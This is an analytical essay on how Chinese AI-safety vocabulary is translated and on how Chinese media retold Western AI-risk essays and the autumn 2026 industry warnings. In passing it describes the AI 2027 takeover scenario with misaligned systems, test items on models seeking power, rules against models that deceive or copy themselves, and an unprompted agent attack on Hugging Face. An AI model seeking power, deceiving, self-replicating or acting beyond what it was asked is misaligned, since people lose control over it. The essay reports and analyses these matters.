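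*Anquan* also has a political use. Sheehan notes that it can refer to "content security", or keeping politically sensitive material from the public. Concordia AI found that several influential industry associations had set up projects or committees on AI safety and security, but that these worked mainly on content and data. Someone who read only the committees' names in English could easily misunderstand what they do.

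English is one of the few languages that separate safety from security, as the Center for AI Policy (2025) points out in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* cover both, as Chinese *anquan* does.

### "Survival risk" and its rivals

The usual Chinese term for existential risk is 生存风险 (*shengcun fengxian*), "survival risk". Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, found it mostly in translations and summaries of foreign research. The term loses part of the English definition because *shengcun* means staying alive, which suggests extinction but not a future in which people survive without any say in it. *Shengcun* is also an everyday word that can describe a small shop's struggle to stay in business.

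Some writers use other renderings. Yao and Zhang (2024), in *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer 生存性风险, which adds the suffix 性 and means roughly "risk of an existential kind". In 2020 the historian of science Wang Yanyu wrote of 重大风险 ("major risk"), which officials also use for financial trouble, and 强人工智能风险 ("strong AI risk"). Another candidate was 生存危机 ("survival crisis"). Benjamin Todd (2018), in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism*, objected that it lacks credibility because it is very close to 生化危机, the Chinese title of the zombie game *Resident Evil*.

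A term's meaning can broaden when its wording changes. Yao and Zhang treat existential risk as something that has already begun. They say its present form comes mostly from 目标偏差 ("goal deviation") and appears in problems with algorithms and jobs, and that it could end in human extinction. A researcher counting titles would correctly count their article as one on existential risk, but it is also partly about what Western writers call present harms.

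Official English translations can mislead in the same direction. The English version of a 2023 Chinese government document on the world's shared future says that the survival of civilisation "has become an existential issue". Gittings points out that the Chinese adjective is 现实 (*xianshi*), which means "actual" or "realistic". The passage is about global crises in general and is grave in both languages, but a search for "existential" in official English texts would find it even though the original doesn't use that word. Gittings (2024) also notes in *China's Perception of Existential Risk* that English searches for "China" and "existential risk" mostly return results about Western politicians who call China an "existential threat".

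### Alignment, misuse and machines that want things

The Chinese term for "alignment" is 对齐 (*duiqi*), which means to line things up evenly, as a word processor does with a margin. Chinese writers often put 价值 ("value") in front of it, which raises the question of whose values. Concordia AI describes a test from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that covers both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. "Value alignment" can therefore mean keeping a powerful system from pursuing aims of its own, or making a chatbot's answers fit local norms. This ambiguity came with the English term, which Western companies use just as loosely.

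Translation back into English can soften a term. A 2025 report from the state think tank CAICT lists 价值对齐失效 among the "unknown risks" of fast-improving models. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, translates this as "value alignment lapses". But 失效 is also used for brakes that stop working, so "failure" would be at least as close, and it sounds much more alarming.

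Translators also disagree about one item in CAICT's April 2024 safety test. ChinAI translates it as "Appeal for power", while Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, use "appeals for rights". Power (权力) and rights (权利) are both pronounced *quanli*, which may explain the difference. Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence concerns machines that seek power, while a machine asking for rights might be a matter of ethics. Elmgren and Guest think, however, that appeals for rights could also reflect concern about loss of control.

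"Misuse" is just as ambiguous. At its launch in Paris, the China AI Safety and Development Association circulated a document whose English version translates 误用 as "misuse" and 滥用 as "abuse". But Zhang Bo uses 误用 for accidents, so someone who matched the English words would classify his accidents as misuse.

### Controllable by whom?

In Chinese, "loss of control" is 失控 (*shikong*), an ordinary word also used for a skidding car or a lost temper. Its subject is usually the thing that goes out of control, so it probably suits an AI suddenly escaping human control better than people gradually handing their decisions over to machines. The English phrase covers the gradual case more easily.

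The word 可控 (*kekong*) means "can be controlled" but does not specify by whom. Senior Chinese leaders have for years used the phrase 安全、可靠、可控, "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", which could equally describe a system that its operators can correct and switch off or a technology that the Chinese state controls and no foreign supplier can cut off.

The grammar allows both readings, so readers have to rely on context. Sheehan judged from the context that the leaders were using the phrase to mean national security and sovereign control, not the technical safety of the systems. A nearby word often shows which sense is meant. The Chinese Academy of Engineering project behind the 2021 paper on AGI risk paired "controllable" with "self-reliant", which describes a country and makes little sense for a program. The paper was largely about whether people could control an AGI, so both senses can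 appear in the same project.

The association's Paris document uses nearly the same phrase as the leaders, 安全、可控、可靠, but the context suggests a different meaning. The phrase appears in a call for countries to invest more in safety research, just after a call for early warning of AI systems that could bring catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Here 可控 ("controllable") most likely means that people can control the system. A nearby mention of chips or foreign suppliers would have favoured the sovereign reading. Some writers may intend both meanings, since a state that wants control over a technology will also want the systems themselves to follow instructions.

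### AGI or general-purpose AI?

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Tongyong* describes something with many uses, like a part that fits several machines. Elmgren and Guest give "general-purpose AI" as the most literal translation of the full term. In English, "AGI" and "general-purpose AI" mean very different things, since general-purpose AI already exists in the form of chatbots.

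A Chinese plan for 通用人工智能 may be a plan for AGI or for better chatbots. Concordia AI reported that local governments in China's three biggest AI centres had issued policies on "AGI or large models", mainly to speed up development. If a translator writes "AGI" every time, officials seem to be racing to build a machine that matches human abilities, when some of them may only want useful software. Any warnings in the same documents will also sound closer to Bostrom's than they are.

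"Superintelligence" is easier to translate. The common term is 超级智能 ("super intelligence"), while Yao and Zhang use 超级人工智能 ("super artificial intelligence"). The longer term excludes biologically enhanced people, whom Bostrom's concept includes, but this seldom matters in an article about AI.

### A name in two languages

The Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety/Security Research Network". The English name reverses the order of safety and development, drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association". It also uses only "safety" for *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security.

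*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests that the reversal may be a way to stress safety abroad while keeping development first at home. The word "Association" may have helped avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The English name wasn't entirely fixed, since Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who announced the body, called it a "Network" in an English-language article around the time of the launch.

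The Chinese order is weak evidence of anyone's priorities, because "development and safety/security" is a stock pairing in Chinese policy writing. Yao and Zhang's abstract uses it too. Whoever chose the English name departed from that order, although nothing in English required it. In September 2024 the scientist Zeng Yi had shown a United Nations audience a slide with an almost literal English version, "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

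The two versions of the Paris document differ in the same way. The Chinese introduction refers to countries' strong wish to cooperate on "AI development and safety governance" (人工智能发展和安全治理). In the English version this becomes "AI safety and governance", without "development". The English version also calls for early warning "thresholds" for dangerous systems, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning. The version for foreign readers puts more emphasis on safety, but the Chinese version mentions catastrophic and existential risk just as plainly.

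### How analysts deal with the ambiguity

Sheehan translates *anquan* as "safety/security" when the context doesn't show which is meant, and otherwise chooses one word. Concordia AI and Ding do much the same. Elmgren and Guest use both words in their translations of source titles, partly to save time, and explain their choice in the main text where it could matter. Using both words accurately reflects the ambiguity, but readers still can't tell from the translation which kind of risk a document covers.

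The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security", and either choice can mislead readers. In February 2024 the standards committee TC260 issued requirements for generative AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the title as "Basic Safety Requirements", while Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, call them "Security Requirements". The committee tells companies to keep out content that violates socialist values and to be cautious about models that can deceive people or copy themselves. Either title would suggest only part of what the requirements cover. Readers might also expect the think tank paper in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), titled "AI Security White Paper", to be about hacking, but its account of "security implications" starts with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics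 and soon turns to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

Studies that search for keywords have all these problems. Wasil and Durgin started from 通用人工智能 and used the results to find further terms, such as 生存风险 and 对齐. They were looking for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, not trying to describe the debate over how likely those risks are. Their collection shows that prominent Chinese experts have made such statements, but it can't show how common the view is. An exact search for 生存风险 would also miss 生存性风险, which has an extra character in the middle, so it would miss Yao and Zhang's article and the association's Paris document. It would miss Wang Yanyu as well.

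Searches for *anquan*, by contrast, return too much. Elmgren and Guest searched for 人工智能安全 ("AI safety/security") combined with Chinese words for testing, standards and international cooperation. This also returns a lot of work on cybersecurity and content control, so they reviewed each institution's work to identify the kind of safety involved. Concordia AI selects research papers by what they study, and acknowledges that its focus on frontier models leaves out many safety-relevant papers on smaller ones. Gittings surveyed a year's contents of six leading foreign affairs journals and found few articles on the crises that the 2023 government document had described. His project doesn't cover AI, but its method would suit the subject because it doesn't depend on guessing the right Chinese translation.

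An accurate translation can go out of date when the term starts to cover different things. CAICT's safety test originally included an item on "anti-humanity" tendencies. The update for early 2025 was still called "AI Safety Benchmark", but ChinAI noted that it reported only on hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. At a Brookings (2025) event, a speaker recalled that participants soon found they couldn't understand each other precisely without shared definitions. They decided on parallel glossaries, in which each side defines the terms for itself. Separate definitions show where the two sides differ, which an agreed compromise might conceal. Progress has been slow. According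 to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 risk-related terms at a meeting in Munich and defined nine of them. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gained one more term in January 2026.

### Can a bad first translation be undone?

Todd's objection to "survival crisis" was part of a wider warning about mass outreach in a new language. He helped build effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has given much attention to existential risk. In 2018 he argued that such outreach creates "lock in", because articles stay online and first impressions are hard to change. He thought the danger was especially high in China, where a clumsy message could also attract censorship.

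Todd's main example was the name "effective altruism". The first Chinese version, 有效利他主义, used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice. It also sounded foreign and like a political ideology, which the government might dislike. Todd wanted people who knew both cultures to write something new, perhaps quoting the ancient philosopher Mozi on concern for everyone instead of the modern philosopher Peter Singer. Until then, he advised talking to small numbers of people in person.

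He later softened this position. He still preferred to start with a capable team of native speakers, but wished he had put more stress on expanding into new languages. Others went ahead with translating books. In *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a post on the movement's forum, gpcn mentions Chinese editions of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, but advises against broad, careless outreach. Ord's title became 危崖 ("perilous cliff"), which keeps the image of a precipice, while Russell's became *AI新生* (roughly "AI's new life"), which loses the idea that machines should be compatible with people.

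Todd's evidence for lock-in came mostly from English, where his careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, couldn't shake off an early reputation for telling people to earn money and give it away. The Chinese record is mixed. "Strong AI" has largely given way to 通用人工智能, and regulators adopted Tencent's term "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfake". But *anquan* is hard to replace. Zhao Xingyu concedes that the strongest objection to his proposal is that laws, standards and textbooks already contain the word. This suggests that a term becomes hard to change more because institutions build it into their rules than because it came first. Waiting for a careful translator also has limits as a strategy, because someone will translate a popular text like Tim Urban's essay whether or not that translator is ready.

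### Does the shared word change how people think?

Zhao Xingyu makes the best case that using one word for both safety and security can lead organisations to miss hazards. He accepts that Chinese researchers know the difference, but argues that they have to explain it afresh each time because it has no settled place in titles, forms, course lists or checklists, and that organisations tend to overlook what their forms don't record. This is plausible for a car review, but he offers no measurements. A test would have to compare how often reviewers miss a hazard when their documents use one word and when they use two.

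The effect probably doesn't go much deeper. When Chinese engineers need a distinction, they add a word, as in 功能安全 ("functional safety") or 网络安全 ("cybersecurity"). Concordia AI, based in Beijing, explains the difference between AI safety and AI security without difficulty. The British government moved an institute's emphasis from safety to security even though English has a word for each.

The ambiguity of *anquan* may even be useful inside China, because it could let people with different concerns work together. A scientist worried about loss of control can propose research under an *anquan* policy that officials wrote with hackers in mind, and neither side has to say whose concern comes first. If that happens, outsiders will find it hard to tell how much of the work is about catastrophe.

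Some critics think the real difference is in what the state wants to protect. The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, from an Australian security think tank, argues that Beijing has adopted a definition of AI safety that puts the security of the regime above human wellbeing. China Media Project also sees a fundamental divergence from Western usage. Evidence for these claims about priorities has to come from what the rules require and what officials enforce, because the rules on subversive content would stay the same even if Beijing adopted the term *anbao*.

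## How do Chinese media report Western warnings?

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. A full Chinese text was online by the next morning, but it contained translation errors more basic than the ambiguity of *anquan*. A repost on the site ctoutiao, *公开信全文* (2023) ("Full Text of the Open Letter"), translated the "intelligence" in "human-competitive intelligence" as 情报 (*qingbao*), which means intelligence gathered by spies, and the "training" of models as 培训, a word for staff training. The English letter asks whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might make humans obsolete, but the translation describes the minds as becoming obsolete. Readers could tell that Elon Musk wanted a pause, but these errors would have made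 it hard to understand why.

Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity site, summarised the letter much better. It kept the fear that humanity could lose control of its civilisation to machines cleverer than people, and concluded that AI development might really have become an out-of-control race. Tsinghua CISS covered the letter in a bilingual glossary entry on the pause (2023). It took no side, but predicted that the signatories would find it very hard to persuade the rest of the technology world. It translated "capability overhang", meaning a model's abilities that its makers haven't yet discovered, as 能力过剩 ("excess capability"), which sounds more like unused factory capacity.

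Some state newspapers went further and backed the letter. *China Daily*'s *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) called a pause the only way to stop high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable. Ten days later, *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity* (Gong, 2023), an opinion piece in *Science and Technology Daily*, called the letter imperfect but right in spirit. Both articles were in English, so they are weak evidence of what the papers wanted Chinese readers to think. They don't show an official line either, since *China Daily* had run the opposite view four days before its editorial. That article, *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (Liu Yukun, 2023), reported that the entrepreneur Zhou Hongyi thought the biggest security risk was not developing such models. Some experts did support the letter, according to the *South China Morning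 Post*'s *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*.

The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports a survey from that week, with 566 anonymous online responses collected by 4 April. About 33% of respondents wanted some kind of pause, 31% opposed one and 30% thought it would have no effect. Yet 91% wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society, and 86% expected large models to be good for society overall. The respondents were not typical of the public, since 92% already knew what a giant AI model was. But they were the sort of people who read technology news, and they were about as divided as the newspapers.

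### Sixty-one articles on four essays

In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Calvin Duff examined 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. All four essays predict superintelligence within a few years. Duff, a British diplomat, did the work during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation.

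| Essay | Main subject | Chinese articles | Duff's estimate of total readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | How the United States could keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | How states might deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
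| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A fictional race between the United States and China | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | The main dangers of powerful AI and the defences against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

Duff found the best summaries on WeChat accounts that specialise in AI, particularly Jiqizhixin and AI Era (新智元), which each have millions of followers and whose articles regularly reappear on mainstream sites. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, where threads about "The Adolescence of Technology" reached nearly 280,000 views and threads about "AI 2027" nearly 200,000. Financial sites also covered all four essays at length, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with safety. "Situational Awareness", for example, got a second wave of attention a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making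 money. State-affiliated organisations showed little interest, though The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-owned news site in Shanghai, picked up two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

Duff classified 85% of the sources, or about 52, as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's claims. AI Era's account of "The Adolescence of Technology" has a typically earnest tone. It repeated the warning that AGI would hang over humanity like a sword of Damocles, and called Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, "gentle and elegant". Amodei is one of the best-known supporters of American controls on chip exports to China, and his essay describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat with a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare".

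Duff calls the pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement", but the 85% figure doesn't support a claim that strong. An account that depends on summaries of foreign AI news has good reason to summarise a famous essay well, whatever its editors think of the argument. Neutral reporting shows that the arguments reach people in a usable form, but not that anyone agrees with them. Duff also decided for himself which articles were neutral.

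The sample also can't show how much of China's AI news concerns catastrophe, because Duff started from four essays and looked for articles about them. Probably not much of it does. According to Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*, Chinese outlets have published dozens of investigations into how AI is affecting people's lives and work. This suggests that Chinese reporters investigate present harms themselves but rely on foreign sources for warnings of catastrophe. To check this, a researcher would have to start from all AI news and sort it by type of risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) did something close to that for six countries, not including China, and found that coverage differed significantly between them for every type of risk except privacy and security.

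Duff's other main finding is that the sources often left out competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Only 43% mentioned it, almost always in passing. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" (roughly a dozen articles) and 18% for "The Adolescence of Technology" (about four), with a little over 20 articles on each. A gap this large is hard to attribute to chance, though articles that borrow from one another are not independent cases.

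Chinese media may keep the race with China in their summaries of "AI 2027" because omitting it would remove most of the story. They may leave out Amodei's remarks about the Chinese Communist Party because those are easier to omit and more dangerous to repeat.

The omissions ranged from light to heavy. One outlet wrote in general terms about misuse of AI "for seizing power", where Amodei had written explicitly about the Chinese government. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a large Chinese provider of financial news, published a nearly complete translation but left out the paragraph that singles out the CCP as a threat. Its readers still got Amodei's general argument that authoritarian rulers could misuse AI, but they weren't told that he had their own government in mind. They would need to know this to understand why he also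 wants to restrict China's access to chips.

### "AI 2027" without the race

The omission did more damage to "AI 2027". In that scenario the American company OpenBrain is ahead of the Chinese company DeepCent, and Chinese spies steal an American model. Signs appear that the AI systems no longer share their makers' goals, but each country fears losing and cuts corners on safety. In one ending AI kills humanity with a biological weapon. In the other a small American committee slows development in time and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

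*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an analysis from 2025, examines nine Chinese items, nearly all from the first few days after the report's publication. The most prominent was AI Era's article, which appeared on WeChat within a day and then on Sina Finance and The Paper. Its headline announced a doomsday timeline in which humans become "NPCs", the background characters of a video game. The article condensed the scenario into eight dates. The most expensive AI in the world appears in late 2025, AI automates programming in early 2026 and replaces some jobs late that year, and by December 2027 a system called Agent-5 is consolidating power while people have only months left in control. The article left out the original's mid-2026 section, in which China wakes up to AGI, and all the other Chinese elements.

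AI Era's timeline is still alarming, but it leaves out the race, which in the original explains why nobody stops when the warning signs appear. Without that explanation, the takeover seems to follow from the technology alone, on a schedule. A reader could come away more frightened than a reader of the English version and have less idea what might be done about it. The article did temper the alarm by ending with experts who thought the scenario unscientific or unrealistic.

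Zhihu users mostly wanted to discuss the race. One thread drew at least 36 answers and 155,480 views. A user named Hu Yiming accepted that progress might be fast, but questioned the scenario's assumptions about how hard alignment is and objected to its treatment of China and chips. Others called the scenario half science fiction and suspected it was written to influence American policy. Arima Kana took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had turned out well. Many complained of anti-China bias. One asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when, by that user's count, 28% of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. Some wanted Beijing to take a harder line on the United States or "reunite with Taiwan". The discussion was bad-tempered in places, but it addressed the scenario as written, unlike the polished article on The Paper.

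The smaller items vary widely. A Bilibili video by the user 7okis retold the early part of "AI 2027" faithfully, including what it says about China, but left out the protests against the Chinese government in the slower ending. A programmer's post on the site Juejin presented the scenario as science fiction and then reported nearly everything in it, including model theft and Taiwan. Liu Wei's personal blog covered the espionage and the Chinese AI's betrayal of its creators, using the thinly disguised name 东大 ("East Big") for China. The blog runs on WordPress, which is hard to use from the mainland, so Liu may live elsewhere.

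One of the study's signs of censorship, a partial podcast upload on Bilibili, is weaker evidence than it looks. An account uploaded 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast with two of the scenario's authors, and the missing part includes the sections on the race with China and on misalignment. But the upload consists of the first four sections in order, and the missing part also includes an innocuous section on whether superintelligence could transform science, so whoever made the subtitles may simply have stopped after the fourth section.

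The two studies disagree about how many people read the coverage. The 2025 analysis reports low engagement "across the board", while Duff puts the readership of "AI 2027" alone at over a million. Much of the difference comes from what each could count. The 2025 analysis mostly covers a few days, and its lowest figures are for minor posts, such as the one on Juejin with 24 views. It had no figures for Sina Finance or The Paper, and the Zhihu thread contradicts its claim of low engagement. Duff worked a year later with more than twice as many articles on the same scenario, but his total is an estimate, and a view doesn't mean that anyone read to the end.

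The disagreement matters because the 2025 study uses low readership to explain why censors had left the "AI 2027" website open. It argues that Chinese censors care most about material that could mobilise large numbers of people. Yet when Duff wrote, after a much larger audience had heard of the four essays, all of them still appeared to be freely accessible in the mainland. The censors may not consider talk of superintelligence dangerous, or, as one reader of the study suggested, they may not have got round to an obscure foreign site. The study proposes watching for new blocks as a signal that Beijing has begun to treat AGI as a matter of national security. A sudden block would be informative, but continued access is hard to interpret because it has too many possible explanations.

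### Who takes China out?

Neither study could watch an editor at work, so we have to infer the causes from what is missing and what isn't.

Editorial taste, and not only censorship, may explain why Chinese articles leave out the AI race between the US and China. Duff suggests that people who follow AI accounts want to hear about technology more than about geopolitics, which would also help explain why "Superintelligence Strategy", an essay about deterrence, attracted only six articles. Taiwan, where mainland censorship does not apply, offers a rough test. In April 2025 Taiwan's *Business Weekly* ran a column on "AI 2027", and the columnist posted an English text of it under the 2025 analysis. The column warns that AI could slip out of human control by 2030 if governments and companies race merely to outpace unnamed "competitors". It mentions China only as the target of American chip controls.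 The columnist was free to describe the race with China and still left it out, so the same omission in a mainland article doesn't prove that its writer feared the censor.

Self-censorship is the best explanation for the cut in the Wall Street News translation, because an editor who was just bored by politics would have removed much more than one paragraph. The headhunting firm's "large state entities" is an even clearer case, since the writer had read "CCP" and looked for a substitute. "East Big" and the science fiction label on Juejin look like the same caution in writers who wanted to keep the content. Duff and the 2025 study both describe self-censorship as likely, but Duff cites the 2025 study on this point, so their findings aren't independent.

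Sites that copy an article also spread its first editor's choices. The three sites that carried AI Era's timeline therefore reflect a single decision about China. Repeated errors are further evidence of copying. AI Era's headline gave the length of "AI 2027" as 76 pages instead of 71, and a small site called Yumiok repeated the error two days later in a post that also omitted China.

There is little sign of a direct order. An order about "AI 2027" would have had to reach AI Era within a day, and it would probably have produced more uniform coverage than the mix of full accounts, partial accounts and jokes that appeared. In a lighthearted post on Tencent News, Liu Pangpang left out DeepCent but kept the line about China waking up, adding that surely it had already woken ahead of schedule. Such orders are secret, though, so outsiders can't rule one out for a particular article. An editor who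 knows the standing rules about the party also doesn't need a new order to leave something out.

Editors may also have a less political motive for cutting the passages on stolen models. One reader of the 2025 study argued that these passages lead Chinese readers to dismiss the whole scenario as "China bad" noise. The Zhihu thread partly supports this, since commenters spent much of it complaining about bias instead of discussing alignment. Cutting the passages may make readers more willing to consider the warning about control, but it misrepresents the original argument.

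### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of gambling with everyone's lives. His posts spread through Chinese technology media within two days, and much of the coverage was long and stayed close to what he wrote. 字母榜's *AI十年内会杀死全人类？* (2026) ("Will AI Kill All of Humanity Within Ten Years?") set out to reproduce all seven posts in full. It argued that they deserved attention because Coxon had worked on making models more capable, while earlier warnings had mostly come from safety staff. ifanr's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) collected similar statements made by seven insiders over four days and gave the URLs of the original posts.

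Chinese retellings of Western warnings can add alarm as well as remove politics, and AI Era (新智元) has done both. Its article *浏览破亿！Anthropic对齐负责人亲认* ("Over 100 Million Views! Anthropic's Head of Alignment Admits It"), which Wall Street News carried, translated Coxon's posts at length, including his view that the world was not on course to prevent a global race. It also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10% and admitting that the company had no solution yet. The article then attributed to him an admission that "we" had built a monster and didn't even have a rope to hold it. Nothing in the replies it quotes from Hubinger resembles that.

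Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026) included the race that AI Era's 2025 timeline had left out, this time between American companies. It presented the resignation in terms of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company believes that slowing down would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. As evidence, it described how Anthropic had loosened its safety policy. In 2023 the company had promised to pause training if the risks became too high, but from February 2026 it promised only to delay, and only if it was in the lead and the risk of catastrophe was significant. The race argument was easy to keep because Coxon had criticised companies and not the Chinese state.

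Yin John (2026), in *Anthropic研究员因担心AGI失控而辞职* ("Anthropic Researcher Quits over Fear of AGI Loss of Control"), kept Coxon's point that new Chinese competitors made safety compromises harder to avoid. But in The Paper, Chen (2026) reported the warning that AI might destroy humanity within ten years under the headline *顶尖AI模型训练师离职，炮轰美国科技巨头* ("Top AI Model Trainer Quits, Blasts US Tech Giants"). Although the two companies are in the US, this headline makes a warning about the whole industry sound like criticism of the United States.

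Four days after the resignation, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. About an hour later, near midnight in Beijing, the blogger Wali Cunfu summarized it on Sina Finance in *Anthropic首席执行官撰文呼吁放缓前沿AI进展，马斯克赞同* (2026). Two days later, the nationalist commentary site Guancha published *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) (roughly, "Brakes or no brakes on AI, they always have to drag China into it"). This article did the opposite of what Duff had found and put China first. It reported Amodei's argument that the "democracies", which it put in quotation marks, should slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China, along with his calls for tighter limits on chips and on the copying of American models.

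Guancha's article gives some indication of what Chinese editors avoid. They can evidently publish articles about rivalry with the United States, and about an American's hostility to China, at least when the article rejects that hostility. It is riskier to report criticism of the Communist Party in a neutral voice, as a faithful translation of "The Adolescence of Technology" would have done.

An outlet's choice of source also matters. Long Yue's article for Wall Street News, *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, reported on Amodei's interview that weekend with the American broadcaster CBS. The article is about biological weapons, outside inspectors and whether anyone could switch off a powerful model. Guancha noted that Amodei did not name China in the part of the interview that CBS released. Chinese readers of the interview therefore saw Amodei as worried about losing control of AI, while Guancha's readers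 saw him as worried about losing to China, though each account was fair to its source.

Commentaries took sides more readily than the summaries in Duff's sample. 锦缎's *阿莫迪的响指* (2026) ("Amodei's Finger Snap") said racers might ask for a speed limit because there really was a cliff ahead or because the leaders wanted to make their lead permanent, and it suspected both. It first explained Amodei's reasons and called them sound: AI was increasingly building the next AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. It then turned to money, pointing out that the monthly increase in Anthropic's annualised revenue had fallen from about $17 billion in May to $5 billion in July.

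DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳* makes a similar case through a Jin Yong martial arts novel that many Chinese readers know well. In the novel, fighters kill each other for a secret manual that gives its owner terrible power, until a master named Wang Chongyang wins a contest, takes the book and forbids even his own disciples to study it. The column accepts that superintelligence is like the manual and that the fear is justified. But it argues that Wang could settle the matter because everyone respected him and he made no money from the book, whereas Amodei sells access to his AI. This reframing is helpful because it preserves the warning about the danger and raises a fair question about who should hold the power to slow AI development.

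ifeng's *AI巨头们要减速，华尔街和特朗普都不答应* (2026) ("The AI Giants Want to Slow Down, but Wall Street and Trump Won't Agree") offered a way to find out whether Amodei meant it. It quoted an American analyst who would believe in the slowdown if Anthropic postponed its stock market listing or announced six months without pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of building a model. Otherwise, the article said, the whole thing might be a moat to protect the leading companies. Anthropic went public in November. On the 30th Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

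Mainland reports of that delay were mostly short and factual. Caixin's *Anthropic和Open AI同日发声关注AI安全 Anthropic暂停新模型训练至少六周* (2026) reported the decision and Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted it. Fan (2026), in *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月*, added that the Democrats were about to regain control of Congress. ifeng's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026) ("Anthropic Puts the Brakes on AI Unprompted") was more detailed and included an American critic's view that the measures were too weak. The headline of ifanr's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) described ChatGPT as urging everyone to stop 卷 (*juan*), slang for exhausting competition that leaves nobody better off. This made an argument about superintelligence sound like one about overtime, because Chinese people normally use the word about school and work.

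None of the first three mentions China. The following week in Taiwan, SETN's *美中AI競賽白熱化！Anthropic執行長喊話全球暫停開發 唯開出1前提* (2026) opened with China. SETN reported that Amodei would support a worldwide pause under a verifiable agreement that included China, but thought Beijing very unlikely to comply. The contrast fits Duff's pattern, though the Taiwanese article concerns a global pause, while the mainland ones concern a single company's timetable. Overseas dissident media went much further. In September the site Aboluowang (2026) had put a sober French radio report on Amodei's first essay under the headline 他存心置北京于死地, roughly "He is out to destroy Beijing".

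Chinese outlets copied one another as quickly as before. Eastmoney's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026) republished ifeng's article 33 minutes after it appeared. DoNews' *Anthropic推迟下一代模型预训练六周以强化安全对齐* (2026), which was online on the evening of 30 November, ends with a notice that an AI model wrote it. It is a competent summary of the delay and of Amodei's proposals for regulation. If such summaries become common, researchers who find a paragraph missing will have to consider whether the model's training led to the omission, as well as whether a cautious editor cut it.

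## Why is AI risk so often weighed against economic development?

Many Chinese commentaries on Amodei's proposed slowdown were about who would profit from it. An older objection in Chinese policy circles is that slowing down is dangerous no matter who proposes it, as in the saying "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." If falling behind is itself a danger, a safety measure that slows growth could make the country less safe.

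### Where the saying comes from

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe the saying as familiar in Communist Party circles. The scholar Zhang Linghan made it the title of an analysis of China's 2023 rules on generative AI. In April 2023 the internet regulator published a draft that required companies to ensure that all their training data and everything their models produced were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Scholars suggested ways to soften the draft, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July reflected many of the suggestions.

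The timing helped those who argued for economic development. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind, and the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China. China's economy was also weak, with growth falling to 3.1% in 2022 and youth unemployment reaching 21.3% in June 2023.

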